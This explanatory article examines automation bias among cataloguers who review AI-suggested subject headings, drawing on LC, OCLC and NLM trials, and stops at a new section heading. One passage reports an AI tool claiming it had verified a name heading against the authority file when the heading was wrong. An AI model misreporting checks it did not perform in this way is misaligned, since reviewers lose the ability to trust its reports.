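# Automation bias in cataloguing and other expert classification: why professionals accept poor AI suggestions, and how to prevent it

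## What automation bias is, and how suggested subject headings reach a cataloguer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and cockpit computers, and researchers have since found it in medicine. Libraries are a newer case. Cataloguers, who describe books so that readers can find them, increasingly start from labels that a machine has proposed, as do medical coders and indexers of scientific articles. Such a label is a suggestion, and the professional who accepts, changes or rejects it is the reviewer. Reviewers sometimes approve a poor suggestion that they would not have chosen themselves.

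### From a book to its headings

A reader interested in television in socialist Eastern Europe may not know of Aniko Imre or think of the words in the title of her book on the subject, *TV Socialism* (Duke University Press, 2016). Libraries help such readers find the book by giving it subject headings, which are standard terms for what a work is about. The terms come from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list that cataloguers share. English-language libraries mostly use the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), and medical indexers use the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH).

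A cataloguer assigns a heading in two steps, first working out what the book is about and then expressing that judgement in the vocabulary (Tang, 2026, *LCSHBench*). The steps require different skills. *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging* (Dobreski and Hastings, 2025) lists quick comprehension of an often complex work separately from fluency in the formal systems that libraries use to represent it.

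*Toward Piloting Computational Description*, a presentation by LC Labs, the Library of Congress's experimental unit, outlines how the Library catalogues an ebook. The cataloguer reads the introduction or the publisher's summary and translates it into LCSH, usually with fewer than five headings. The cataloguer then searches for similar works to see how colleagues treated them and to keep books on one topic together, adds a class number, the code for the book's place in a subject scheme, and checks the whole record. Mentors look over trainees' records, but established cataloguers review their own, so no second person in this workflow would catch a poor heading that an established cataloguer accepted.

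The vocabulary step is harder than picking from a list. LCSH holds about half a million authorised headings, and cataloguers extend them with subdivisions after a double dash. *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings* (Miller, 2026) gives the series "Art, Renaissance", "Art, Renaissance--Italy" and "Art, Renaissance--Italy--Florence". A long manual governs which parts may follow which.

LC Labs built a prototype in which language models drafted records from ebooks, and its sample record is for Imre's *TV Socialism*. The record's five headings include "Television and politics--Europe, Eastern" and "Television broadcasting--History--20th century--Europe, Eastern". Both fit the topic, but the parts of the second are in the wrong order, because the place belongs before "History". A person who knew the book well could miss this error without also knowing LCSH. A cataloguer fluent in LCSH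 would spot it, but would still have to open the book to decide whether it needs a heading for socialism as well as one for television.

### Where the suggestion comes in

The most widely available example comes from OCLC, the library cooperative that runs WorldCat, a shared catalogue of several hundred million records. On 8 December 2025 OCLC (2025) announced machine suggestions for Dewey numbers, Library of Congress class numbers and LCSH headings in its two cataloguing programs, Record Manager and Connexion. The feature had been in Record Manager since 25 September. According to OCLC's *WorldShare Record Manager release notes, September 2025* (2025), every type of suggestion is off by default, and a cataloguer needs a special user role to see any.

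OCLC (2026) explained in slides for a cataloguers' meeting in February that the software takes the names, title and summary from the unfinished record, finds the WorldCat records most like it, and sorts their class numbers and headings into a list. It does not use the text of the book. For *TV Socialism*, the program would look for books with similar descriptions and suggest the class numbers and headings that earlier cataloguers gave them, without establishing what Imre wrote about. A thin summary produces poor matches, so OCLC's instructions for Connexion say that records with a name and a summary get the best results.

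In Record Manager, the cataloguer presses a button to open a window of suggestions, each beside a tick box. According to OCLC's *View AI Metadata Enrichment suggestions*, nothing enters the record until the cataloguer ticks a box and clicks "Insert". Connexion works in much the same way, with up to three suggested classifications and five headings. This is an advisory list, from which the reviewer must pick what goes in. A pre-filled suggestion is already in the record and stays there unless the reviewer removes it. A cataloguer who does nothing therefore lets in a poor heading if it is pre-filled, but keeps it out if it is only on an advisory list. OCLC's annual report of November 2026 describes the suggestion appearing on the screen while the cataloguer "decides whether it stays", which would suit a pre-filled suggestion better than the tick boxes in OCLC's help pages.

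Each suggestion in Record Manager links to the WorldCat record behind it so that the cataloguer can verify it. This helps, but the record describes a different book, and it shows only that a cataloguer once thought the heading right for that book. To judge whether the heading is right for *TV Socialism*, the cataloguer needs to examine *TV Socialism* itself.

Cataloguers in OCLC's pilots reported saving up to 20 minutes per title, and many described the tool as a "safety net" for details they had missed. The announcement gives no figure for how often the suggestions were right.

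OCLC has made few public changes since then. In February 2026 it said it would study which suggestions cataloguers select and work on the suggestions' quality and relevance. OCLC's *WorldShare Record Manager enhancements digest* lists no further AI feature after September 2025, but this is weak evidence because the digest has no entries at all for 2026. The annual report describes the same suggestions and also mentions early pilots in which language models generate subject terms from article abstracts. Use of those articles rose by more than 50%, which reflects how many people found them but does not measure how many of the terms were correct.

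The Library of Congress has also tested a tool of its own. Its staff turned about 20.3 million catalogue records into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts they represent are similar. For a record without headings, this "subject assistant" returns similar records whose headings a cataloguer could reuse or modify, according to Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026). The Library said that because the method uses only real records there is "no risk in generating false or hallucinated subject headings". This should prevent invented headings, but the tool can still suggest a genuine heading that doesn't fit the book. When language models compose headings freely, the results tend to look well formed but break the Library's rules, according to Chan's *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*.

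Borrowing headings from existing records can also repeat errors. OCLC's suggestions come from WorldCat, and cataloguers send their finished records back to WorldCat. If a reviewer accepts a poor heading, OCLC can then suggest it for the next similar book, this time drawing on a real record that contains it.

### Two kinds of error

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept of automation bias in aviation research in the 1990s, partly with NASA's support. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that the bias can produce. A commission error happens when people follow a machine's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the machine did not detect it.

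Both errors can occur in cataloguing. Suppose the suggested headings for *TV Socialism* include "Television broadcasting--Soviet Union", borrowed from a book with a similar summary, and the cataloguer ticks it without checking which countries Imre covers. If Soviet television is not one of the book's subjects, that is a commission error. Now suppose a third of another book on television is about advertising, but none of the five suggested headings covers it. A cataloguer who ticks three good headings and moves on because the record looks complete has made an omission error. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because everything in the record is correct.

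The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, defines automation bias as the tendency of users to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". This definition fits a cockpit well, because the pilot can see a gauge that contradicts the computer. In cataloguing, the contradictory information is usually inside a book that the cataloguer has not opened, so there may be nothing to discount. It is more useful to ask whether the cataloguer looked inside the book.

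Automation bias can therefore occur without causing an error, as when a reviewer accepts a suggested heading without reading it and the heading happens to be correct.

### Inattention, anchoring and justified reliance

Automation bias appears to be more than ordinary carelessness, which would affect people equally with or without an automated aid. Skitka tested this with 80 undergraduates, who each flew eight simulated flights, holding a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18.

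On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 81% when it was 94%. These were students doing a simplified task, so the rates should not be assumed to apply to professionals. But the experiment does show that having an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats automation bias and complacency, which means becoming less watchful over a machine, as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role.

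Anchoring is the pull of a first value or label on a later judgement. The first label can come from a colleague's guess or an old record copied from another library, as well as from a machine. A cataloguer who rejects "Socialism--Europe, Eastern" and then considers only other headings that begin with "Socialism" has thought about the choice, but the first label has narrowed it. In plain automation bias, the cataloguer accepts the suggested heading without thinking about it.

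In pathology, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the two separately. They asked trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and again, after a two-week break, with a machine's estimate in view. They counted a case of automation bias whenever wrong advice overturned a first answer that had been right. For anchoring they looked at how far the final answer moved. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice:

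weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the machine gives 60% and the final answer is 50%, the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Subject headings have no such scale, since there is no numerical distance between "Socialism" and "Television and politics". Researchers could still make a before-and-after comparison by asking cataloguers for their own headings, then showing them the suggestions and seeing what they change. Rosbach and colleagues also note that the two biases overlap, and that some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias.

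Giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. Despite their errors, Skitka's students did better with the aid, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 events, against 83.68 without it. So accepting a suggestion is not in itself a sign of bias. Reliance is justified when the reviewer has grounds to expect the tool to be right on that kind of task, and those grounds can differ between fields of a record. A cataloguer might reasonably skim machine-transcribed titles and authors, where the Library of Congress found accuracy of up to 99%, but still check every subject, where accuracy was below 50% according to *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*.

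### When is a heading wrong?

Accuracy figures for suggestions usually come as two numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of suggested headings that are right, and recall is the share of right headings that were suggested. Suppose a tool suggests 10 headings for a small batch of books that should have 8, and 6 of the suggestions are right. Precision is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60, and recall is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A cataloguer could make a commission error by accepting any of the 4 wrong suggestions, or an omission error by failing to add either of the 2 missing headings.

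Somebody has to decide which 8 headings are right, and trained cataloguers often disagree. LC Labs notes that agreement between cataloguers on subjects is "often quite low (under 50%)". Tang reports that older studies of indexers commonly found 10% to 50% agreement on exact terms. Tang's own, much larger study compared the subject headings that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had given the same 465,187 works. The three libraries had identical sets of headings for only 39.4% of the works, and 35.6% of all the headings came from only one of the three.

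Yet all three shared at least one heading for 93.3% of the works, comparing only the part before the first double dash, and they had nothing in common for just 0.2%. They disagreed mostly about how specific to be and which subdivisions to add. Libraries copy one another's records, which inflates agreement. When Tang kept only works that three separate agencies had catalogued, agreement fell by four or five percentage points. But that check used the lenient test of one shared heading, and copying may have inflated the figure for identical sets more.

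All this makes precision and recall less reliable than they look. Suppose another good library would have assigned 2 of the 4 "wrong" suggestions in the example. If they are counted as right, there are 8 right suggestions out of 10, and 10 right headings in all. Without any change to the tool, precision and recall both rise to 0.80.

Those 2 headings are defensible alternatives: a cataloguer could justify each of them from the book and the rules, even if the reviewer would have chosen differently. One library might describe *TV Socialism* with "Television broadcasting--Social aspects--Europe, Eastern" and another might prefer a heading for the history of broadcasting in the region. Neither choice is a mistake, so a cataloguer who accepts a defensible alternative has not made a commission error.

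A suggested heading can be poor because it doesn't fit the book or because it breaks the cataloguing rules. LC Labs asked expert reviewers to mark suggestions as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong. Their comments describe both problems, such as a place subdivision that left out some of the places a work covered, and subdivisions in the wrong order. Rule violations can be very hard to see. Miller gives the example "Art, Early Renaissance--Italy--History", which looks valid because the manual generally allows "--History" under topical headings, but the manual bars it under this one.

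Managers who want to know whether reviewers are catching poor headings usually have only the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers approve. On its own, a high rate could mean that the suggestions are excellent or that reviewers aren't checking them. If reviewers approve 9 of the 10 suggestions in the example and only 6 of the 10 are right, at least 3 commission errors have gone through, but a manager can't tell this without knowing how many suggestions were right. A more direct test is the seeded error, a known wrong suggestion placed among the real ones to see whether reviewers notice it. It must be a heading that no competent cataloguer would defend. If it is only one that the tester would not have chosen, a reviewer who accepts it may simply disagree with the tester.

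## How to check a suggested heading, and which errors to look for

A cataloguer can find out from the vocabulary whether a suggested heading exists, but only the work itself can show whether the heading fits. A full check covers both, in five steps:

1. Read enough of the work to state its subject in one sentence.
2. Confirm that each suggested heading exists in the vocabulary, in exactly that form.
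3. Compare each heading with the sentence, to see whether it names the right topic and is neither too broad nor too narrow.
4. Look for parts of the sentence that no suggested heading covers.
5. Accept, change or reject each heading, and add any that are missing.

Dobreski and Hastings recommend a shorter check, in which the cataloguer confirms that a heading exists, that it has the meaning the tool gives it, and that no narrower heading would be better. This check covers only the headings the tool suggested, so it can't reveal a subject that the tool missed.

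Researchers have often measured how accurate suggestions are, but nobody appears to have timed the separate steps of checking them. It is still fairly clear which steps are slow.

### State the subject first

Titles and publishers' summaries are often a poor guide to what a book is about. According to the Library of Congress's manual, a title can be misleading, cryptic or more general than the work (cited in *Leave the Judgment to Me*, a cataloguer's 2026 essay). The table of contents, introduction and conclusion usually give a better idea.

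Checking a heading rarely requires reading the whole book. The German National Library found that one of its indexing programs lost only a moderate amount of accuracy when it used the first 30,000 characters of a book instead of the full text (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*). The researchers suspect that the opening pages usually contain a table of contents or another summary. People read differently from software, but those pages are a sensible place to start.

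The sentence should mention every subject that is large enough to need a heading. Syracuse University's *Subject Heading* guide limits headings to concepts that take up more than 20% of a work. Under that rule, a book on television that is one-third about advertising needs a heading for advertising, even if the tool didn't suggest one.

This is the slowest step, and the rest of the check depends on it, because a cataloguer who can't say what a book is about can't tell whether a genuine heading belongs on it. A cataloguer working without suggestions would have to do the same reading, so the tool doesn't create extra work here. A good suggestion can save time on finding and building headings, but cutting the reading time as well weakens the check.

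### Look up every heading

A search of the Library of Congress's online vocabulary will show whether a heading exists. Its record shows the authorised form, the variants that lead to it, and whether cataloguers may add a place. The record may also include a scope note, which explains when to use the heading.

This step catches invented headings, which were very common in early tests of chatbots. Holstrom (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot to suggest headings for 40 works, ten of which did not exist. About 41% of Copilot's headings and 26% of ChatGPT's were not authorised. For Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about bias in search engines, Copilot produced eight headings that all looked relevant, but two, "Racism in technology" and "Discrimination in information technology", were not in the vocabulary. The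 Library of Congress had used "Google", "Search engines--Sociological aspects" and "Discrimination".

Name headings need the same search. Bryant and Dortmund describe the Bukowski case on OCLC's research blog, from a working group on AI that OCLC ran for library managers in 2024. Someone gave an AI tool a guide to an archive and asked for name headings that matched the Library of Congress's name file. The tool returned "Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994", with a statement that it had verified the heading. The authorised heading is "Bukowski, Charles", without dates. The dates are right, which can make the false heading look more careful than the real one. A language model can produce the words "verified against the name file" without having searched the file, so the reviewer needs to open the record.

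A heading can be correct even if it doesn't turn up in the search, because a string with subdivisions may have no record of its own. In Tang's test sample, only 41% of the headings that librarians had assigned were in the vocabulary file as complete strings. The figure rose to 85% when Tang compared only the part before the first double dash. If a heading with subdivisions is missing from the file, the reviewer should look up its first part and then check the subdivisions against the manual.

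A single term is quick to look up, but a long string can be slow to check because the manual has more than 300 instruction sheets and the rules differ by type of heading. Chan notes, for example, that a cataloguer checking "Painting, Canadian" has to consult the sheet on art headings to learn which subdivisions are allowed. Chan connected Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the Library's live vocabulary file and found that this was not enough to make its headings defensible at every stage. When Chan asked Claude to justify some of its strings, it acknowledged relying on its training and did not cite the manual.

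### Why a real heading can still be wrong

Software can do the simple lookups. In *Better Recommendations* (2025), Tang and Jiang propose sending a language model's suggested terms to the Library of Congress's online data service and returning the results to the model so that it can revise the terms. Tang built this into a free browser extension, the LCSH Recommendation Tool, which marks real headings in green and invented ones in red.

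Cataloguers can easily read too much into a green mark, which shows that a heading is in the vocabulary file but not that it fits the book. The file holds headings and the relations between them, but no information about the book being catalogued. A search for "Television broadcasting--Soviet Union" gives the same result for a history of Soviet television as for a cookery book. No improvement to the lookup can change this, because whether a heading fits depends on the book as well as the heading.

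In *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool*, a librarian who tried the extension on theses found that even the real headings it suggested were "often too broad or irrelevant". The reviewer puts the tool's accuracy at 50–60% in science and engineering and 70–80% in the humanities. These figures seem to come from the tool's own validation score. If so, they measure how closely its terms matched existing headings, not how well they suited the theses. The reviewer liked the tool best for hard science and engineering, subjects "beyond my knowledge", where it scored lowest. A cataloguer who doesn't know the subject can still check that each heading exists, but is poorly placed to notice when one doesn't fit.

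In a 2025 German competition, subject librarians judged each program's top 20 terms for 50 records as correct, incorrect, or technically correct but irrelevant. The winning program scored 0.88 when the organisers counted irrelevant terms as correct and 0.77 when they did not, according to *Annif at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task* (2025). The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for good terms near the top of the list. So a noticeable part of even the best program's higher score came from terms that were technically correct but that a librarian would not want in the record.

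A tool's explanation can make a bad suggestion more convincing. When Dobreski and Hastings asked Copilot to classify a book on bush walking, it gave a Dewey number for hazardous materials and explained that the terrain and camping fuel could make the activity dangerous. Cataloguers would probably reject that number, but similar reasoning would be harder to reject in a field they don't know.

### Test the breadth, then look for gaps

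The manual tells cataloguers to "assign headings that are as specific as the topics they cover". A reviewer can test this by looking at the narrower and broader terms in the heading's record. If a narrower term describes the whole book, the suggestion is too broad. If the suggestion leaves out a substantial part of the book's subject, it is too narrow, unless another heading covers the rest.

Dobreski and Hastings give examples of both. For a book on the naming of butterflies, the expected heading was "Butterflies--Nomenclature". ChatGPT suggested "Butterflies", which would group the book with everything else on butterflies. Gemini suggested "Butterflies--Nomenclature--History", although nothing in the title indicated a history. Of ChatGPT's 23 wrong answers in the LCSH test, 11 lacked a necessary subdivision and only one was on the wrong topic. But the questions came from a textbook for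 beginners, and the titles were chosen to be very descriptive. Wrong topics would probably be more common with less descriptive titles.

Place names deserve particular attention. LC Labs reported that reviewers in the Library of Congress's trials regularly complained about headings that needed a place and didn't have one. Checking whether a heading is too broad or too narrow takes longer than looking it up, because the reviewer has to compare several terms with the book, but the written sentence makes this much easier.

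That sentence is also the best way to find missing subjects. The reviewer can check which heading covers each phrase in it. Any phrase that no heading covers is a possible omission error. This check is quick if the suggestions cover everything, but if they don't, the cataloguer has to find the missing heading from scratch.

Long lists of suggestions can still have gaps. Holstrom judged ChatGPT's headings incomplete for 12 of the 30 real works and Copilot's for 7, although each chatbot usually gave six to ten headings per work. The chatbots also found subjects that people had missed. The Library of Congress's record for *Biking Uphill in the Rain*, a history of cycling in Seattle, has only two headings, for cycling and urban transport. The chatbots added public health and climate change. Their headings for these topics weren't authorised, but they could prompt a cataloguer to check whether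 the book says enough about either topic to need a heading for it.

### Accept, change or reject

The four grades from the Library of Congress trials (acceptable, too broad, too narrow and wrong) correspond fairly directly to the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer accepts an acceptable heading and rejects a wrong one, which is about a different subject. A heading that is too broad or too narrow is usually worth correcting because the tool has found the right area, and adding a subdivision or a second place name is often enough.

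A heading graded "wrong" may still have the right topic. Reviewers in the trials wrote about 250 comments on headings they had marked as wrong, and many of the recurring complaints were about form. The model sometimes put subdivisions in the wrong order, gave a subdivision without its main heading, or put an organisation's name in the field for topics. Some comments even described headings that were too broad or too narrow, which had their own grades. A cataloguer who rejected all of these would throw away some useful work. If the topic is right and the form is wrong, it makes more sense to repair the heading.

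The reviewers graded the suggestions they saw, so none of the four grades applies to a missing heading. The last step therefore includes adding missing headings as well as judging the suggested ones.

### A worked example: the Salween Peace Park

*Leave the Judgment to Me* describes a book for which these steps make a large difference. In May 2025 the essay's author was cataloguing Tomas Cole's *Possessed Landscapes*, about conservation and sovereignty in southeast Myanmar. The book covers the creation of the Salween Peace Park, a protected area managed by Indigenous Karen communities. According to the publisher's summary, Cole explains the park through Indigenous ideas of ownership and autonomy, and argues that the demand for a protected area is closely tied to the demand for self-determination.

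The cataloguer looked through the book, noted possible subjects and read about the park. The park was an obvious candidate for a heading, but the cataloguer rejected it because the book describes how the park came about and has little information on the park itself. After settling on nine headings, the cataloguer tried Tang's browser extension, which works from a book's title, author, table of contents and abstract. It suggested six headings, with the park first.

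| Suggested heading | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Salween Peace Park (Myanmar) | Wrong. The park is the setting for Cole's argument and not the subject of the book. |
| Indigenous people--Land tenure--Myanmar | Right topic, wrong form. The cataloguer used "Indigenous peoples--Land tenure--Burma". |
| Nature conservation--Myanmar | Possibly a defensible alternative to the cataloguer's "Conservation of natural resources", once the place name is corrected. |
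| Self-determination, National--Myanmar | Wrong. The heading is tied to nationalism, which the book's idea of sovereignty opposes. |
| Political ecology--Myanmar | Open to argument. The cataloguer did not use it. |
| Myanmar--Politics and government | Too broad. It would suit almost any book on the country's politics. |

The essay itself objects to the park, to national self-determination and to the place name. The other entries in the table are the same check applied to the remaining suggestions.

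All six headings contain "Myanmar", although the authorised form is "Burma". The extension is supposed to check its suggestions against the Library of Congress's file, and the cataloguer could not explain how the error got through. Anyone who looked up the place name would have caught it, even without opening the book.

A lookup would not have helped with "Self-determination, National", because it is a real heading. It also looks like a good match, because the word "self-determination" appears in the publisher's summary. The cataloguer had already rejected it after checking its place in the vocabulary and reading Cole's introduction, which presents the book's examples as radical alternatives to the usual ideas of ownership and sovereignty.

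The suggestions also omitted land use and the Indigenous ideas behind Cole's argument. The cataloguer had used "Ethnoscience" for those ideas because the vocabulary treats "Indigenous knowledge systems" as a variant of that term. The cataloguer thought "Ethnoscience" marginalised Indigenous people, but nothing better was available.

Other cataloguers might dispute some of the nine headings. Four of the five topics appear twice, once for social aspects and once for political aspects, and Chan gives six headings as the manual's general maximum. The cataloguer also wished they had thought more about "Autonomy". The park is still not the main subject, but these doubts show that much of the disagreement between a person and a tool can be a matter of judgement.

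The cataloguer doubts that starting from the suggestions would have saved time, because they would still have had to check each one and find the missing subjects. That seems right for a book this difficult, but it is weaker as a general argument. The essay reports only informal trials of one tool and acknowledges that giving the tool more of the text would probably have improved the results. For a simple book with five good suggestions, most of the vocabulary work would already be done.

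### How accurate the suggestions are

Testers have measured accuracy in such different ways that their scores can't be compared directly. One of the fairest comparisons is also one of the oldest. At a Finnish workshop in 2019, 48 people evaluated subjects that human indexers and four algorithms had assigned to 50 documents. *Annif and Finto AI* (Suominen, Lehtinen and Inkinen, 2020) reports that the best combination of algorithms came close to the human indexers in quality, but the evaluators rejected significantly more of its suggestions than of the indexers'. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the algorithms were not modern language models.

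The Library of Congress has run the longest series of trials on LCSH. It tested about five open-source models on ebooks in 2022–23, then built prototypes in 2023–24 that suggested terms to cataloguers as they worked. *Exploring Computational Description*, which summarizes both phases, reports accuracy of around 85% for identifiers, authors and titles, but 50% or less for subject headings, genres and dates. *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, which staff presented in August 2025, still gives figures below 50% for subjects and genres. The Library requires 95% for full automation.

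The gap between 50% and 95% is partly due to how accuracy was measured. In the second phase, LC Labs counted a prediction as accurate only if it exactly matched the existing record. Human cataloguers would probably score below 95% on that test too, because they often word their headings for the same book differently. The reviewers' grades are more informative because reviewers could accept more than one answer.

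Dobreski and Hastings tested free chatbots on 50 LCSH exercises in May 2024. ChatGPT scored 54%, Gemini 26% and Copilot 10%. The scoring was generous, because an answer with several headings passed if any one of them was right. But the versions they tested, such as ChatGPT 3.5, are now several generations old, so the scores don't indicate how well a chatbot would do for a cataloguer today.

Two tests from the summer of 2026 are more recent. Both report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

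F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A tool with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75 would have an F1 of about 0.67. Tang asked DeepSeek's chat model, a general-purpose language model, to suggest headings from the catalogue descriptions of books in 15 languages. Its F1 was 0.16 for exact headings and 0.38 when Tang compared only the part before the first double dash. The model was much better at finding the topic than at building the heading, and a reviewer can fairly easily fix a badly built heading if the topic is right. But an F1 of 0.38 means the model often missed the topic too, at least when it had only a catalogue description to work from.

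Kähler and colleagues had subject librarians at the German National Library rate suggestions as false, slightly useful, useful or very useful. A group of language models working together scored highest. Its precision, with partial credit for partly useful terms, was 0.60 when the models were given only a book's title and 0.63 when they were given its first 30,000 characters. When compared with the headings that librarians had already assigned, its F1 on titles was only 0.38, against 0.47 for the best conventional program. The librarians rated the language models above that program largely because the models produced fewer false terms and more that were at least slightly useful. But the librarians were rating how well a term would work as a search for the book, which is a looser standard than the library's cataloguing rules.

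None of the tests described here used the strongest models available in late 2026. The German test, for example, used open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3.1. Newer models would probably score higher, perhaps much higher, but no published figures measure the difference. Chan has designed a comparison that tests Claude from its training alone, then adds the live vocabulary file and the manual. This could show which errors each addition removes, but Chan's August 2026 paper has no results yet.

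The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In 2020, Suominen and colleagues observed that algorithms make "very silly mistakes" where people make understandable ones. In *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026) used models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to draft whole records for 87 early dissertations at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries. None of the output departed completely from the task, but they found subtle variations that are harder to detect in quality checks. When they gave GPT-4.1 the same title page twice and changed only the requested file format, it named the university that granted the degree as "Universiteit Leiden" in one record and "Academia Lugduno-Batava (Leiden University)" in the other. Both names refer to the right university, so a reviewer who saw only one record would have to look up the name to know whether it was the authorised form.

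## What experiments show about experts and wrong suggestions

One of the experiments closest to a cataloguer's daily work took place in 2002 at the US National Library of Medicine, whose indexers assign MeSH headings to journal articles for the MEDLINE database. The software is now obsolete, but the indexers worked from an advisory list much like OCLC's.

The National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) describes a test with ten volunteer indexers, whose experience ranged from less than two years to more than twenty. Each indexed one issue of a journal in their own field, such as *Nature* or *Pediatrics*, and the finished records went into MEDLINE as usual. The Medical Text Indexer (MTI), a computer program, used each article's title and abstract to suggest about 25 headings. The Library chose a long list because it wanted high recall,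 even if that meant somewhat lower precision.

Precision was indeed low, averaging 0.29. For the 272 articles that the Library analysed, MTI suggested 7,216 headings, of which 2,099 appeared in the finished records. The indexers left out about seven in ten suggestions. Average recall was 0.55, so nearly half of the headings they used were not on MTI's list. Recall was higher, at 0.81, for each article's main topics.

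These indexers clearly did not accept everything the program suggested, and they rated their confidence in its accuracy at an average of only 3.9 out of 10. Yet the list seems to have influenced some of them. Six comments warned of misleading terms. "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed," wrote one indexer, who added that the list made it tempting to use more overlapping headings.

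Firmer evidence came by accident from a questionnaire that indexers answered after each article, about the five highest-ranked suggestions they had not used. Four indexers then went back and added a heading they had seen there, one of them twice. One wrote that they had not planned to add a gene heading but changed their mind after the questionnaire. Another had left out "Data Collection" because they didn't realise that MeSH uses it for surveys, so that addition was probably a correction. The Library didn't assess whether the five additions improved the records.

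When the Library asked whether the list had changed how they indexed any article, four indexers said no. One of them wrote, "I would not let it change my way." Another said no, then mentioned that a questionnaire had reminded them of a term they had meant to add. The published answers are anonymous, so we can't tell whether any of the four had also added a heading, but people may not be good judges of how much a list affects them.

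The experiment can't show how often the list caused an error, because no comparison group indexed the same articles without suggestions. Many of the 2,099 headings that appeared in both the list and the records were probably ones that any indexer would have used. One volunteer complained that some of the accurate suggestions were so obvious that nobody would need a list to think of them.

In an earlier trial in 1997, the Library used pre-filled suggestions. The indexers worked through them much as they would revise a beginner's record. The Library concluded that this added to their intellectual burden, so it switched to an advisory list. The 2002 report gives no error counts from the earlier trial, so the two trials can't be compared on how many poor headings each arrangement lets in. The advisory list didn't remove the problem for everyone. One indexer in 2002 spent time searching articles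 to find out why MTI had suggested certain terms, and said that "it was like revising rather than indexing."

### Why agreement is weak evidence of quality

When researchers have no agreed set of correct headings, they often measure consistency instead, which is the extent to which two indexers choose the same terms for the same work. In *The HIVE impact*, White, Willis and Greenberg (2012) tested HIVE, a demonstration system that suggested terms from several vocabularies, including LCSH, and reported that its suggestions made indexers more consistent.

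White and colleagues recruited 31 librarians, programmers and other information professionals at workshops in 2011. The participants described records from Dryad, a repository of scientific data. In one task they made up keywords without help, and in the other they chose controlled terms with HIVE's suggestions in view.

This design introduced suggestions and a controlled vocabulary together, so consistency could have risen because of the vocabulary alone. For example, one person might describe a dataset with the keyword "global warming" and another with "climate change", but a controlled vocabulary would have both use the same term.

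A gain in consistency would also be hard to interpret in a better-designed experiment. One common measure, known as Rolling's, is:

consistency = 2 × shared headings ÷ total headings assigned by both indexers

If two cataloguers working alone each give *TV Socialism* four headings and have one in common, their consistency is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. If a tool shows them both the same list, and each accepts the same three headings and adds one of their own, their consistency rises to 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, even when one of those three headings is wrong for the book.

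When two people choose a heading independently, their agreement is some evidence that the heading is right, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. If both took it from the same list, their agreement is much weaker evidence. White and colleagues caution that consistency alone is not a measure of quality.

A larger experiment on text annotation, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), shows how this can mislead. The researchers recruited 410 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to read quotations from community discussions and mark the themes in each, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs. Some worked without suggestions. Others saw a list of themes suggested by a language model, sometimes with a note that it came from AI. Another group saw the suggested themes already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quotation,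 and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

The workers accepted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as an answer key to score the language models. The models scored significantly higher when the key came from people who had seen the suggestions, even though the models had not improved, because those people's labels had moved towards the models' answers.

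The workers who had suggestions felt more confident but spent longer on each quotation. In the main part of the experiment they took 66 to 91 seconds, depending on the model and the display, compared with 54 seconds for people working alone. Some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did no worse on simple comprehension checks, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

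The crowdworkers were not cataloguers and had no professional reputation at stake. The themes were also matters of interpretation, so a worker who adopted a suggestion had not necessarily made a mistake. The problem with the answer key still applies to libraries. The National Library of Medicine calculated MTI's precision from records by indexers who had already seen MTI's list. If the list persuaded them to use headings they would otherwise have left out, even the low figure of 0.29 is too high.

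For *Cataloger acceptance and use of semiautomated subject recommendations* (2022), Hahn trained a subject-suggestion tool on about 9.3 million pairs of titles and subjects. Cataloguers then judged how useful its suggestions were and whether they would include them in their descriptions. Their preferences matter to anyone introducing such a tool but, like an acceptance rate, don't show whether cataloguers catch poor suggestions. The medical experiments that follow involved different work, but they are more informative on this point because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

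### Lists and pre-filled labels in medical notes

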